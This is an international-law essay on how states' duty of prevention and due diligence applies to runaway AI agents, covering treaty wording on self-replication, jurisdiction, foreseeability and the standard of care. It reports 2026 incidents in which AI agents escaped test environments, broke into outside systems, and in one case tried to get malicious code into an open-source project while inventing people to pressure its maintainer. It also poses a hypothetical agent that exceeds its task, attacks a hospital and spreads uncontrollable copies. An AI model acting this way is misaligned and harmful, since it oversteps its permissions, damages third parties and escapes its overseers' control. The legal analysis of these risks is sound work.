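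The procedural duties to assess risks and notify other states work in the same way as the duty to warn. *Pulp Mills* is the clearest example. The ICJ found that Uruguay had breached its duties to notify and negotiate with Argentina, but did not find that it had breached its duty to protect the river. Argentina won little more than a declaration, which the Court considered sufficient redress. The Court also treated an environmental impact assessment as a requirement of general international law where a planned industrial activity may cause significant cross-border harm, in particular to a shared resource. A state of origin would argue that training an AI agent is not that kind of activity, so a claimant would do better to base a duty to assess AI systems on ordinary diligence or a treaty than on that passage alone.

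The Seabed Disputes Chamber also listed impact assessment among the "direct obligations" that a sponsor owes independently of its duty to supervise the company, and said that compliance with them is relevant to whether the sponsor was diligent. A missed assessment can therefore be a breach in itself and, if harm later occurs, evidence of poor care. Under the seabed regime, a sponsor is still liable only if damage occurs. The Chamber called this an exception to customary law, which does not generally require damage.

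### Four outcomes

The table applies these rules to a state whose laboratories run agents that could reach foreign networks. "Harm" means significant harm in another state.

| | Harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Adequate care** | No breach of the duty of prevention. The victims may have a claim against the company under national law. | No breach. |
| **Inadequate care** | Breach, from the start of the harm until it ends. Compensation also requires a causal nexus. | Probably no breach of the duty of prevention. A missed assessment or warning can still be a breach of its own. |

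The top-left outcome is hard on the victims, and it applies only if the state continues to take care after the harm begins. Sompong Sucharitkul, a Thai member of the Commission, argued in 1978 that a state must mitigate the damaging effects of an event it failed to prevent. A government that inspected a laboratory properly but then ignored a request to shut down an agent would move to the bottom row, at least for the damage that followed.

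Whether a negligent state has breached the duty can depend on luck. If two governments neglect identical laboratories, only the one whose agent happens to damage a foreign hospital will have breached it. A state at risk that wants to act before harm occurs should base its complaint on a specific step that the state of origin failed to take.

### Wording a ban on self-replication

States could change these outcomes by agreeing to a ban on self-replication, but firm-sounding words do not always create an obligation of result. The likely effects of four possible clauses are:

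- *"Each party undertakes to prevent self-replication."* This is an obligation of conduct. The parties to the Genocide Convention "undertake to prevent" genocide, and the ICJ held that this requires effort and not success.
- *"Each party shall ensure that no self-replicating system leaves its territory."* This is probably also an obligation of conduct, because the Seabed Disputes Chamber took "ensure" to mean due diligence.
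- *"Each party shall make it a crime to release a self-replicating system."* This requires a specific step. A state would breach it by not passing the law, even if no system ever escaped, but would not breach it merely because one did.
- *"No self-replicating system shall leave the territory of a party."* This is probably an obligation of result.

Even the last clause leaves some doubt. In *Colozza v. Italy* (1985), a man complained that an Italian court had tried him in his absence. The European Court of Human Rights treated Italy's duty as one of result, but it still examined what more Italy could have done. The Commission concluded in its *State responsibility* commentary that the distinction between conduct and result had not decided the case. Negotiators who want a guarantee should therefore add that a party is responsible for any escape, whatever measures it took. They should also address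 force majeure, which a state cannot plead if it has assumed the risk of the situation occurring. The treaty could provide that each party assumes the risk of escape.

The main advantage of an obligation of result would be simpler proof. An affected state would have to show that a system escaped from another state's territory, but not what that state's officials did or failed to do, since those officials hold that information. The breach would also occur when the system left, before it harmed anyone. A state that accepts the obligation gains the same advantage against every other party.

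In return, the state would be responsible for escapes that no reasonable government could have stopped. Another member of the Commission, Calle y Calle, warned it about this kind of burden in 1978. He said that Latin American countries had once faced a "claims industry" in which stronger states made them pay for virtually unavoidable damage. A small country that hosts foreign companies' data centres might reasonably fear the same. A strict ban could also encourage concealment, because a government that reported an escape would be admitting a breach.

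Negotiators can choose a rule between these extremes. The Seabed Disputes Chamber noted that treaties on nuclear energy and oil pollution combine strict liability (liability without fault) with limits on the amount owed. The International Law Commission (2001) confirmed that states may agree to replace the ordinary consequences of breaking a particular rule with specific ones. A ban could therefore make each party responsible for every escape, cap the compensation, and lift the cap for a government that was careless or hid the escape. Governments would have a reason to take care and report quickly, and victims would receive some compensation even when the state had done all it could.

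## Identifying the states that owe the duty

A state can breach the duty of prevention only if it owed that duty. In the Trail dispute, the state that owed it was easy to identify because the smelter was in Canada. Identifying that state is harder with AI, because a company may train a model in one country, store it in another and sell access to customers in a hundred more, and each government involved can point to another that was better placed to act.

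### Territory, jurisdiction and control

In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ described the duty as covering activities within states' "jurisdiction and control". *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons* (Brunnée and Schrijver, 2023) lists three later judgments that reaffirm it. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) uses "or" instead of "and", so either jurisdiction or control is enough. The Commission also added "territory" to emphasise the tie between a state and what happens on its soil.

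The Commission treated territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction. If an activity takes place in a state, that state must comply with the duty, and if two states claim jurisdiction over the same activity, the territorial claim prevails. For AI, the duty would therefore fall first on the state where the machines are located. The main exception is for foreign ships in innocent passage through coastal waters, where the flag state must comply instead. A state that hosts another government's servers under an immunity agreement, as Luxembourg does for Estonia, could argue for a similar exception.

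A state's jurisdiction also covers activities outside its territory that international law authorises it to govern, such as those on its ships on the high seas. A state may generally pass laws governing its own companies' conduct abroad, but may not send inspectors into a foreign data centre without the host government's consent. The Commission acknowledged that such questions are complex and did not try to settle them all.

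"Control" here means control over territory, not over a machine. The International Law Commission used the word for a state that governs a place without legal title, for example after an occupation or an unlawful annexation. It relied on the ICJ's 1971 opinion on Namibia, which South Africa went on administering after its right to do so had ended. The Court held that "physical control of a territory, and not sovereignty or legitimacy of title" makes a state liable for acts affecting other states. An occupying state would therefore be responsible for a data centre in the occupied zone.

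Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, argues that all three links rest on the state's closeness to the risk and its power to influence it. On his account, jurisdiction, normally a state's right to make and enforce rules, becomes a duty to use that right. This explains the links well, but it does not make influence a fourth link. Serbia's influence over the killers at Srebrenica did give it a duty, but that duty came from the Genocide Convention. A state whose only tie to a runaway system is that a local company made the chips would have a good defense to a claim under the customary duty. For states that do have a link, influence helps determine how much they must do.

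Human rights courts have their own test of jurisdiction. According to ASIL's *Inter-American Court of Human Rights’ Advisory Opinion on the Environment*, tribunals had generally required a state to control either foreign territory or the victim, which would rule out most claims about cross-border pollution. Colombia asked the Inter-American Court to clarify the law because it was worried that large construction projects could damage the sea and coasts of a whole region. In Advisory Opinion 23/17, the Court accepted that people abroad can fall within a state's jurisdiction if the state effectively controls the activity that harmed them. On this reasoning, patients whom an AI agent injures abroad could hold the laboratory's home state to its human rights obligations.

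That claim faces several obstacles. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that jurisdiction outside a state's territory is exceptional and that courts should interpret it narrowly. *A New Extraterritorial Jurisdictional Link Recognised by the IACtHR* welcomes parts of the opinion but criticises the Court for leaving the limits of the new jurisdictional link unclear. The United States has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights declined to extend jurisdiction in this way when young people from Portugal sued 32 other states over climate change.

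### How far a home state can control its laboratories

A government can have a great deal of power over models that a private laboratory runs on its own servers, although a government accused of neglect may claim otherwise. The United States showed this in June 2026. Anthropic had released a model called Fable 5 on 9 June and had also given a smaller group of users Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for every customer. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it did so because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

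The models were off worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot, academics at an Australian university, observed that access had always depended entirely on American jurisdiction, wherever the user was. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June.

The order worked after requests had apparently failed. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A state that only asks a laboratory to be careful, when it could issue an order, may struggle to show that it made adequate efforts. Anthropic also agreed to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release, which will make it harder for the United States to say that it did not know of a danger.

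The legal basis is less certain. The government probably relied on export control law, under which the Commerce Department can immediately require a company to get a licence by sending it a letter, without the usual public consultation. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, found this theory at least plausible on its face. An essay for the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether giving someone access to a hosted model counts as "releasing" it to them, as the theory requires. That question would matter in an American court, though Hyland-Wood and her colleagues expect that the government would change the regulations if it lost there. An international court would not accept gaps in a state's own law as an excuse.

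The episode is weaker evidence about runaway AI than about hosted services. The government was worried that outsiders could bypass the model's safeguards, whereas the 2026 intrusions began in companies' own tests. The directive's terms did not prevent American employees from running the models internally, so a similar order might not stop such a test. R Street also argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. The company's own servers are such a chokepoint, but copies on other machines would bypass it.

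### An agent that crosses seven states

Suppose a company in state A develops a model and stores its weights in a data centre in state B. On 1 March, a customer in state C starts an agent to process a firm's invoices. The agent goes beyond its task, rents servers in state D and, on 3 March, uses them to disable the records system of a hospital in state E, which harms patients. E traces the intrusion and alerts A, B, C and D on 5 March. By April, copies of the system are running in states F and G, and neither the company nor the customer can stop them.

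A's duty begins long before March. The Commission held that a state must keep trying to identify activities that carry a risk of significant harm abroad, and that the standard is what a properly informed observer would have seen. The Commission added that a safe activity can become risky, as a sound reservoir might after an earthquake. A test that reveals a dangerous new ability in a model would have a similar effect. A should therefore have had rules and inspections in place before the release, and after E's alert it should order the company to cut the agent off.

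A might object that its company only built the model and that the harmful activity took place in D. E could answer that the company was also still running the model as a service while the agent attacked the hospital. This is a better answer than relying on the Commission's definition of a state of origin, which includes a state where activities "are planned", because that phrase probably refers to projects that have not started yet.

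B owes the duty because the data centre is on its territory. Large data centres are easy to notice, so B should know from the outset who uses them and should require protection against theft or escape of the weights. If the company defies A, B can still send the police and cut the power, which A cannot lawfully do there. But A's regulators are likely to know much more than B's about how the model behaves. Under the Commission's rule for such overlaps, each state must comply individually and, when appropriate, jointly. A should therefore tell B what the model can do, and B should be ready to shut it down.

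C has to do little before 5 March, because no government can vet every firm that uses an agent for its invoices. After the alert, C must make the customer stop the agent and keep the records of what the customer asked the agent to do.

D's position resembles Albania's in *Corfu Channel*, since the intrusion comes directly from its territory. D probably could not have known of the intrusion on 3 March, but it has to act after the alert. Kreuzer points out that servers and cables fall within the territorial state's jurisdiction even when private companies own them, and that a state may have to force those companies to interrupt data flows or preserve evidence. If D discovers on 5 March that none of its officials has the power to force them, its failure was not passing the necessary law earlier.

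E is the victim and does not owe the duty to itself, although human rights law requires it to protect the hospital's patients. If the agent then uses the hospital's computers to enter another country's network, E also becomes a state of origin. It must isolate those computers once it knows, or ought to know, about the intrusion.

The table shows how each state's position changes when copies spread.

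| State | What it owes once copies spread | Means it still has |
|---|---|---|
| A | Prevent further escapes, warn other states, and make the company share whatever helps them find and stop copies | Full authority over the company, none over machines in F and G |
| B | Find out whether the weights left its data centre and close the gap | Inspection and shutdown of the data centre |
| C | Keep the customer's records available, and act on any copies in C | Orders to the customer |
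| D | Clear the rented servers and trace where copies went | Orders to the hosting company to disconnect servers and disclose records |
| E | Stop the hospital's machines from harming others | Direct access, with the hospital's help |
| F | Find and disconnect copies as soon as it knows or should know of them, although it had no part in making them | Police, courts and a cyber emergency team |
| G | Make the same effort within its means, ask for help and pass on what it learns | Few technicians, and perhaps no legal power over the machines' owners |

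### Transit states and states with little capacity

The agent's traffic may also cross countries that have no other connection with it. Kreuzer argues that these states are not exempt because they can, in principle, influence what passes through. The 2021 UN group of governmental experts likewise mentioned wrongful acts "emanating from or transiting through" a state's territory, though in a voluntary norm. The principle is sound but requires very little in practice, because a transit state usually sees only encrypted data that looks much like other traffic. The state would have to act only if someone identified the agent's traffic and the state could block it without cutting off other users.

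State G has a clear territorial link but few means. Kreuzer argues that a state is not responsible for failing to do what is beyond its economic or technical capacity, apart from some minimum measures that every state must take. In the ICJ's 2005 case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, Judge Tomka insisted that weak government presence in part of a country does not remove the state's duty of vigilance there. The majority was more lenient, finding that the Congolese government had not tolerated rebel groups in a remote border region, partly because it had been unable to stop their activities.

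The two views are compatible if the link determines whether G owes the duty and G's capacity determines how much it must do. G would breach the duty if it ignored a warning from E or refused an offer of technical help without reason. Poverty is a weaker excuse for a government that invites an AI company to build a large data centre and has nobody to inspect it, because that government chose to take on the risk.

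### Acting through cloud and compute providers

D's government may not know about the agent, but the company that rented out the servers has a customer record and can close the account. *From Compute to Coercion*, an abstract from the National University of Singapore's law faculty, proposes that states meet their due diligence duty by regulating such companies. A state could require providers to identify customers, preserve records, report certain high-risk activity and suspend access in defined cases. The duty would remain the state's, since the proposal does not claim that international law binds the providers. What a state must require of them would depend on factors such as the gravity and likelihood of the harm and the provider's leverage over the customer.

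The proposal concerns influence campaigns, surveillance and cyber operations that fall short of a use of force, not runaway AI, but it applies fairly well to B and D. It would give D someone to contact on 5 March, but the customer's identity may reveal little, since the invoice firm in C is respectable. If D's neighbours do not ask for identification, customers with something to hide will rent servers in those states instead. Providers also cannot help with copies on machines they do not own, so the governments of F and G would have to find those copies themselves.

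### Copies that nobody controls

A and its company could make the more basic objection that the duty covers only activities under a state's jurisdiction or control, and by April nobody controls the copies. A cannot enter F to switch them off, and a duty of reasonable care cannot require the impossible. On this view, the duty ends when the system escapes, which is when other states need it most.

The duty depends on a state's authority over the place or the activity, not on whether anyone can still control the software. Each copy runs on a physical machine, nearly always on some state's territory, so states F and G owe the duty even though nobody controls the copies. The flag state would owe it for a copy on a ship at sea.

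The objection fails for A because A's duty was to supervise the development and running of the model while these were under its jurisdiction, before the harm occurred. Canada was held responsible for the Trail smelter's fumes although nobody could retrieve them. If A neglected this supervision and the copies later cause significant harm abroad, it is no defence that they are now out of reach. A must also still do what it can, such as warning other governments and making its company help them.

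The objection still has some force against A, because E would have to show that an informed observer could have foreseen an escape. It is stronger under human rights law, because a court following the Inter-American approach would ask whether A effectively controlled the activity that caused the harm. A would argue that the relevant activity was the running of the copy in F, not the development work at home, and no court has decided which of these activities matters for the test.

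F and G raise a more practical problem. If copies of a runaway AI reach sixty countries, sixty governments owe the duty, but many will not know they have a copy and some will be unable to remove it. So the law can identify a responsible state for every machine and still not get the machines switched off.

### When several states are responsible

More than one state may have failed E. Under article 47 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, if several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state may invoke the responsibility of each. It cannot recover more in total than it lost, and a state that pays may seek a contribution from the others. If A and B ran a joint inspectorate that neglected the data centre, article 47 would apply. In 1992, the ICJ allowed Nauru to sue Australia alone over the mining of its phosphate, although Australia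 had administered the island together with Britain and New Zealand.

In the hypothetical, however, the failures are more likely to be separate. A did not supervise its laboratory, B did not secure its data centre and D ignored the alert. Article 47 does not strictly cover these failures, because they are different wrongs that contributed to the same damage. The Commission's commentary addresses this situation with the example of several states that each discharge pollutants into a river. Each state's responsibility depends on its own conduct and obligations. The Commission also noted that, in *Corfu Channel*, nobody had suggested that another state's part in laying the mines reduced Albania's responsibility for failing to warn.

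E should therefore plead each failure as a separate wrong. This also protects its claim at the ICJ, which will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the responsibility of a state that has not accepted its jurisdiction. E could claim that D ignored the alert even if A, which had the most power over the system, refused to appear, because that claim does not require any finding about A.

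## Judging what a state knew or should have known

A state does not have to prevent harm that nobody could have foreseen, but it cannot escape responsibility by choosing not to investigate the risk. Once a tribunal has established which states owed the duty of prevention, it has to determine what each of them knew or should have known, and when. For runaway AI, what a state should have known changes quickly. In early 2025, a government could reasonably have treated an AI agent breaking into a foreign company's systems as a remote possibility, but by October 2026 it no longer could.

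### Actual and constructive knowledge

Actual knowledge is what a state's officials knew, for example because a laboratory had reported a dangerous test result to them. Constructive knowledge is what they should have known. The ICJ used both in the Srebrenica case, and the International Law Commission did the same in its commentary on transboundary harm, where a state "must know or should have known" that an activity carries a risk of significant harm.

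In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice (1949) concluded from indirect evidence that Albania must have known about the minelaying. This was a finding of actual knowledge, although lawyers often cite the case for constructive knowledge. The Court refused to presume that Albania knew or ought to have known of an unlawful act in its waters merely because it controlled them. It added, however, that a state in that position may have to give an explanation and cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. The state may also have to say, up to a point, how it used its means of inquiry. If an agent attacks a foreign hospital from rented servers, a tribunal should therefore not assume that the host government knew. The government will still have to explain what it could have learned from the hosting company and whether it asked.

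A government does not automatically know what the laboratories in its country know. But the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems, is part of a government department, so the British government has actual knowledge of what the Institute finds. Other governments can hardly claim that they had no way of learning what it publishes. The Commission expects a state to make reasonable efforts to inform itself, so a government that does no testing and never asks laboratories for their results could still have constructive knowledge of what they would have told it.

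How specific a state's knowledge must be depends on the rule. Unlike the *Corfu Channel* rule, the duty of prevention does not require knowledge of particular acts. It is enough that a properly informed observer should have seen the risk. If no such observer could have seen the danger, later harm does not prove that there was a risk. If one could have seen it, the state cannot defend itself by showing that the operators underestimated the danger or were unaware of it.

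The degree of harm should be foreseeable too. A government that expected AI agents to copy a few files from companies abroad did not necessarily foresee that they would cause a blackout.

### How large the risk must be

The duty covers only some dangers, depending on the combined effect of their probability and magnitude. Under article 2 of the Commission's articles on prevention, a "risk of causing significant transboundary harm" includes a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The Commission excluded activities with only a very low probability of harm that would be significant but not disastrous.

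Some invented numbers make this easier to see. Suppose that one AI service has a 20% chance of causing $5 billion in damage abroad, and another has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion. Multiplying probability by damage gives the expected cost:

- 20% × $5 billion = $1 billion
- 0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion

Both services would probably cross the threshold, although the second will probably never hurt anyone. A service with a 0.1% chance of causing $5 billion in damage would probably fall below the threshold, because its expected cost is only $5 million.

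The Commission did not prescribe this calculation or put figures on "high", "low" or "disastrous", so the arithmetic is only an aid. It also leaves out whether the harm can be repaired. A state might be able to compensate its neighbours for $5 billion in damage, but few could pay $1 trillion, and no payment would restore lives. The period matters as well, since a risk of 0.1% a year becomes about 2% over twenty years. A government that ignores a one-in-a-thousand danger will look sensible 999 times out of 1,000, which makes such dangers easy to neglect.

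### Precaution when experts disagree

Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for runaway AI, and experts' guesses differ enormously. Under the precautionary approach in international environmental law, uncertainty alone does not excuse delay. The best-known version, principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, covers only cost-effective measures.

Governments and courts disagree about whether precaution is a binding legal principle. During a trade dispute over hormone-treated beef, the European Communities claimed that it was customary law, while the United States regarded it as more of an "approach" than a principle. In 1998, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide the question. In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber saw a trend towards making it customary law. The version of the ICJ's 2025 climate opinion that the United Nations circulated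 discusses it under the heading "Precautionary approach or principle", which leaves the name open.

A claimant can avoid much of this dispute by treating precaution as part of due diligence instead of a separate rule. The Seabed Disputes Chamber took this approach when it held that a state fails to show due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" because the evidence is still insufficient. The International Law Commission also wrote that prevention could involve acting out of "abundant caution", without full scientific certainty, to avoid serious or irreversible damage. The Commission's articles are not limited to the environment, so its version fits AI better than the Rio text does.

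Precaution matters most when a government's advisers disagree. A government that does nothing until they agree has in effect adopted the most optimistic estimate. Suppose half of the advisers put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.1% and the other half at 0.001%. If the government gives both estimates equal weight, the chance is 0.0505% and the expected cost is $505 million. That is about half the expected cost under the higher estimate, but about fifty times the expected cost under the lower one.

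This reasoning needs a limit, because anyone can invent a trillion-dollar disaster and attach a small probability to it. The danger must be "plausible", meaning that some evidence points to it, beyond the fact that nobody can rule it out. Precaution also does not relieve the claimant of proving its case. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ accepted that a precautionary approach might help to interpret the river treaty, but not that it reversed the burden of proof.

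### The evidence up to early 2026

Governments had heard general warnings about loss of control before AI agents were in wide use. As *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* records, Britain's deputy prime minister told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Governments including the United States, China and the United Kingdom then signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm, possibly through unintended problems of control. In January 2024, the UN Secretary-General spoke of an "existential threat" from runaway AI development. The signatories of the declaration cannot easily claim they had never considered the danger. But a politician can endorse a warning without examining it, so these statements are poor evidence of how likely the danger is.

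Developers' own tests provided more specific evidence. In September 2024, OpenAI reported on a security exercise that a fault had made impossible to complete as intended. Its o1 model reached the goal anyway through a misconfigured part of the test environment. The model did no damage outside the company, but an informed observer could have concluded that an agent under test might pursue its goal in ways its testers had not planned.

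The first *International AI Safety Report*, written for a group of governments by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in January 2025. It found general agreement that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control in the extreme sense, but deep disagreement about future systems.

Governments have had measurements, as well as opinions, of AI models' ability to self-replicate. The UK AI Security Institute breaks the process into component tasks, such as obtaining computing power, and has models attempt them in controlled settings. Its *RepliBench* study, in April 2025, found that models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but could do many of the components and were improving rapidly. By the end of that year, the Institute had measured a rise in models' success rate on such tasks from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It cautioned that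 success in simplified tests did not mean that models could replicate under real conditions.

If replication took five independent steps and a model succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time, even if no one tried to stop it. But an agent that can make hundreds of attempts needs only one to succeed. The sensible conclusion in early 2026 was that self-replication in the outside world was not an immediate danger but was worth preparing for.

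Two further publications bear on what governments should have known at that point. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations, and that the model had carried out most of the operation. The report showed that AI agents could carry out intrusions on real networks, although the model had not run away, since people chose the targets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that current systems still lacked the capabilities for an extreme loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

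A tribunal would probably start with the second of these, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as a guide to informed opinion at the time. In the climate opinion, the ICJ relied heavily on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The AI report carries less authority because governments do not approve it line by line, as they do the panel's summaries. Both sides could use the AI report, with the respondent state quoting its assessment of current systems and the claimant quoting its assessment of where they are heading.

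### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems although nobody had told them to. In the best-known case, described by the law firm HSF Kramer, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had deliberately switched off some of their safeguards. The models escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own five days later. OpenAI said that it had not foreseen the behaviour and had learned of it only from Hugging Face's disclosure.

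Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). OpenAI has also confirmed that its agents took part in an earlier incident, in May, at RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers.

Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American companies, so the July intrusion was not a simple case of transboundary harm. It is still strong evidence of the risk of such harm, because the agents' methods would also have worked across a border. The intrusion surprised OpenAI, but it may still have been foreseeable, because the Commission's test depends on what an informed observer should have seen, and OpenAI had published the o1 episode almost two years earlier. However, that episode had not spread beyond the company, so a government that had read about it could fairly say that it had not expected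 a days-long attack on another firm.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. An outside partner had left a supposedly isolated environment connected to the internet. A commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal articles, adds that two of the three organisations learned of this only when Anthropic called them months later. By late September, Anthropic had reported four such cases. Scarcella and Merken's reporting on Meta's models, and the intrusion into a Medicare portal, show that the problem extended beyond two companies' testing arrangements.

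Poor containment also does not explain the results the UK AI Security Institute reported about a week after Anthropic's disclosure. In 122 test runs, with internet access deliberately allowed, it found 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions were concentrated in ten runs, about one in twelve. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project and invented people to put pressure on the project's maintainer. These tests cannot show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, but the British government now had a measured frequency from its own institute.

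The Mondaq commentary argues that AI's opacity makes negligence impossible to prove, because nobody can trace or predict an agent's decisions. This is much less convincing as a defence for a state, which needs only to have foreseen that agents of this kind could cause this kind of harm, even if nobody could have predicted how a particular agent would get into a particular company. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who expects later defendants to find it harder to rely on the absence of precedent. Calo was discussing American lawsuits against companies, but the point also applies to governments, which can learn of earlier incidents from the news.

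Governments also heard the warnings in person on 7 September, when Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Türk asked the countries that host AI development to agree on what the technology must never do.

On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the ambassadors. Bengio told them that agents had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks, and that the dangers were "real and imminent". No member of the Council can now plausibly deny knowing that agents have escaped from tests. Bengio's description of the wider dangers as imminent is weaker evidence. He is an eminent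 expert, but he was also arguing for governments to license the most advanced AI, and other experts disagree with him.

### What a diligent government could have foreseen

The table sets out what a government that followed the published evidence could have foreseen for each degree of runaway behaviour.

| Degree | Early 2025 | Early 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its task | That an agent under test might take unplanned routes to its goal. A serious intrusion abroad was possible, but no public case pointed to one. | That an agent could break into real networks, and might do so without instructions. | That it will probably happen again. Several companies have disclosed cases, and a government institute has reproduced the behaviour. |
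| An AI system replicates itself onto outside machines | That it might become possible. Informed observers thought that existing models could not do it. | That models were improving quickly at the component tasks, though real conditions remained a serious obstacle. | That agents can already enter outside machines, which is one of the necessary steps. There is no public record of an agent completing the rest outside a test. |
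| Nobody can stop the system | That some experts feared it. Evidence was mostly theoretical. | That experts still disagreed, while systems were becoming more autonomous. | That agents have acted for days before their developer noticed. No evidence shows a system resisting every attempt to stop it. |

A tribunal should use the column for the time when the state should have acted, even if the harm came later. Suppose a government approved a laboratory's testing arrangements in early 2025 and an agent escaped from them in October 2026. The approval may have been reasonable at the time. But the government's duty to identify risks continues, so the tribunal would also ask why it had not reviewed the arrangements again after July 2026.

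The same evidence counts more against some states than others. The United States hosts the companies whose agents broke out and has arranged to test some of their models before release, so it probably knows more than the table shows. A small country with no AI laboratory could not be expected to follow every technical paper, but by October 2026 it could have learned of the intrusions from newspapers or UN discussions.

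### How far the sceptics' case goes

Sceptics can accept that all of these incidents happened and still argue that the evidence for a catastrophic loss of control is speculative. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system's aims conflict disastrously with people's, by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that it is uncertain whether the true risk is above zero.

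The incidents do not refute them. OpenAI had lowered its models' safeguards for the test, and by its account the models went to "extreme lengths" for a narrow testing goal, which is different from seeking power or trying to survive. People detected the intrusions and ended them. Many observers also suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products. Bengio acknowledged this suspicion before the Security Council and replied that independent experts had validated the evidence. But they validated what the agents did, not how likely a catastrophe is.

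How much this helps a state depends on the harm. It does not help with agents that exceed their task, because the duty requires only a risk of significant harm, which a state can see without predicting a catastrophe. With self-replication, a state can still point to the gap between component tests and real conditions, though that gap has narrowed since the Institute gave its warning because agents have now entered real companies' systems.

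The sceptics' argument is strongest for a system that nobody can stop. The Commission does not make a state of origin bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences, and a state could argue that fears about future systems are not "plausible indications". That argument would probably succeed for early 2025, but it is less persuasive for October 2026. Several of the conditions for losing control have now occurred, such as agents leaving their test environments and working unnoticed for days. A low probability of disaster is enough, but a claimant would still have to explain how those events could lead to disaster.

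A government that finds the sceptics convincing still has to keep checking whether they are right. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policymakers to prioritise reducing uncertainty, so a government that relied on their conclusion but tested nothing and asked its laboratories for nothing would be ignoring their advice.

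## Setting the standard of care

A government must take care in proportion to the risks it ought to have foreseen. It can largely leave alone an AI agent that sorts a firm's invoices, but not one that can break into other companies' networks. International courts have long held that due diligence varies in this way, but they gave few details until 2024 and 2025, when three courts went much further in advisory opinions on climate change. Two of them called the standard of care for greenhouse gas emissions "stringent", and the third called it "enhanced". Only some of the judges' reasons for using those words apply to AI.

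### The factors of care

ITLOS (2024) listed the main factors in its opinion of 21 May 2024, and the ICJ's opinion of 23 July 2025 added the last one in the table. The AI examples are illustrations that do not come from the courts.

| Factor | Effect on the care due | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Science | New findings can raise the standard, and a state must look for them. | Tests show that models can now enter real networks, so inspection rules written before then need review. |
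| International rules and standards | Current standards count, even if they are not binding. | A state ignores a widely accepted norm on isolating test environments. |
| Severity and probability | The likelier and graver the harm, the more care a state owes. | A laboratory that tests cyberattacks needs closer supervision than a shop with a chatbot. |
| Capability | A state with more money, expertise and authority must do more. | The United States owes more than a country that rents out a few servers. |
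| Urgency | A state has less room to delay. ITLOS named this factor without explaining it. | A government receives an alert that an agent is inside a foreign hospital's network. |
| Available technology | A state should use readily available means, although their cost matters. | Cutting a test environment off from the internet is cheap. |

The ICJ also counted precaution, risk assessment, notification and consultation as elements of due diligence. Columbia Law School's *Doing the utmost* (2025) combines the courts' lists and stresses that the Court did not treat due diligence as a duty in itself, although some states had argued that it was one. McDonald had also argued in 2019 that due diligence is not a duty in itself.

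Neither court assigned weights to the factors, which can conflict. In a poor country that hosts a very large data centre, high risk raises the standard of care while low capacity lowers it. An adviser therefore has to argue for a particular level of care from the facts of each case.

### The law of the sea opinion

In December 2022, a commission of small island states asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what the parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea must do to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution from greenhouse gases, and to protect the marine environment from climate change. The Tribunal answered unanimously (ITLOS, *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31*, 2024).

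The Tribunal held that greenhouse gas emissions are a form of marine pollution, so Article 194(1) of the Convention requires states to take all necessary measures against them. It interpreted this as an obligation of conduct, with due diligence as the standard. It based the level of diligence required on evidence from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. That evidence showed that emissions pose a high risk to the sea, in terms of both the foreseeability and the severity of harm. Scientists also broadly agreed that warming of more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels would have severe consequences. The Tribunal concluded that the standard was stringent "given the high risks of serious and irreversible harm".

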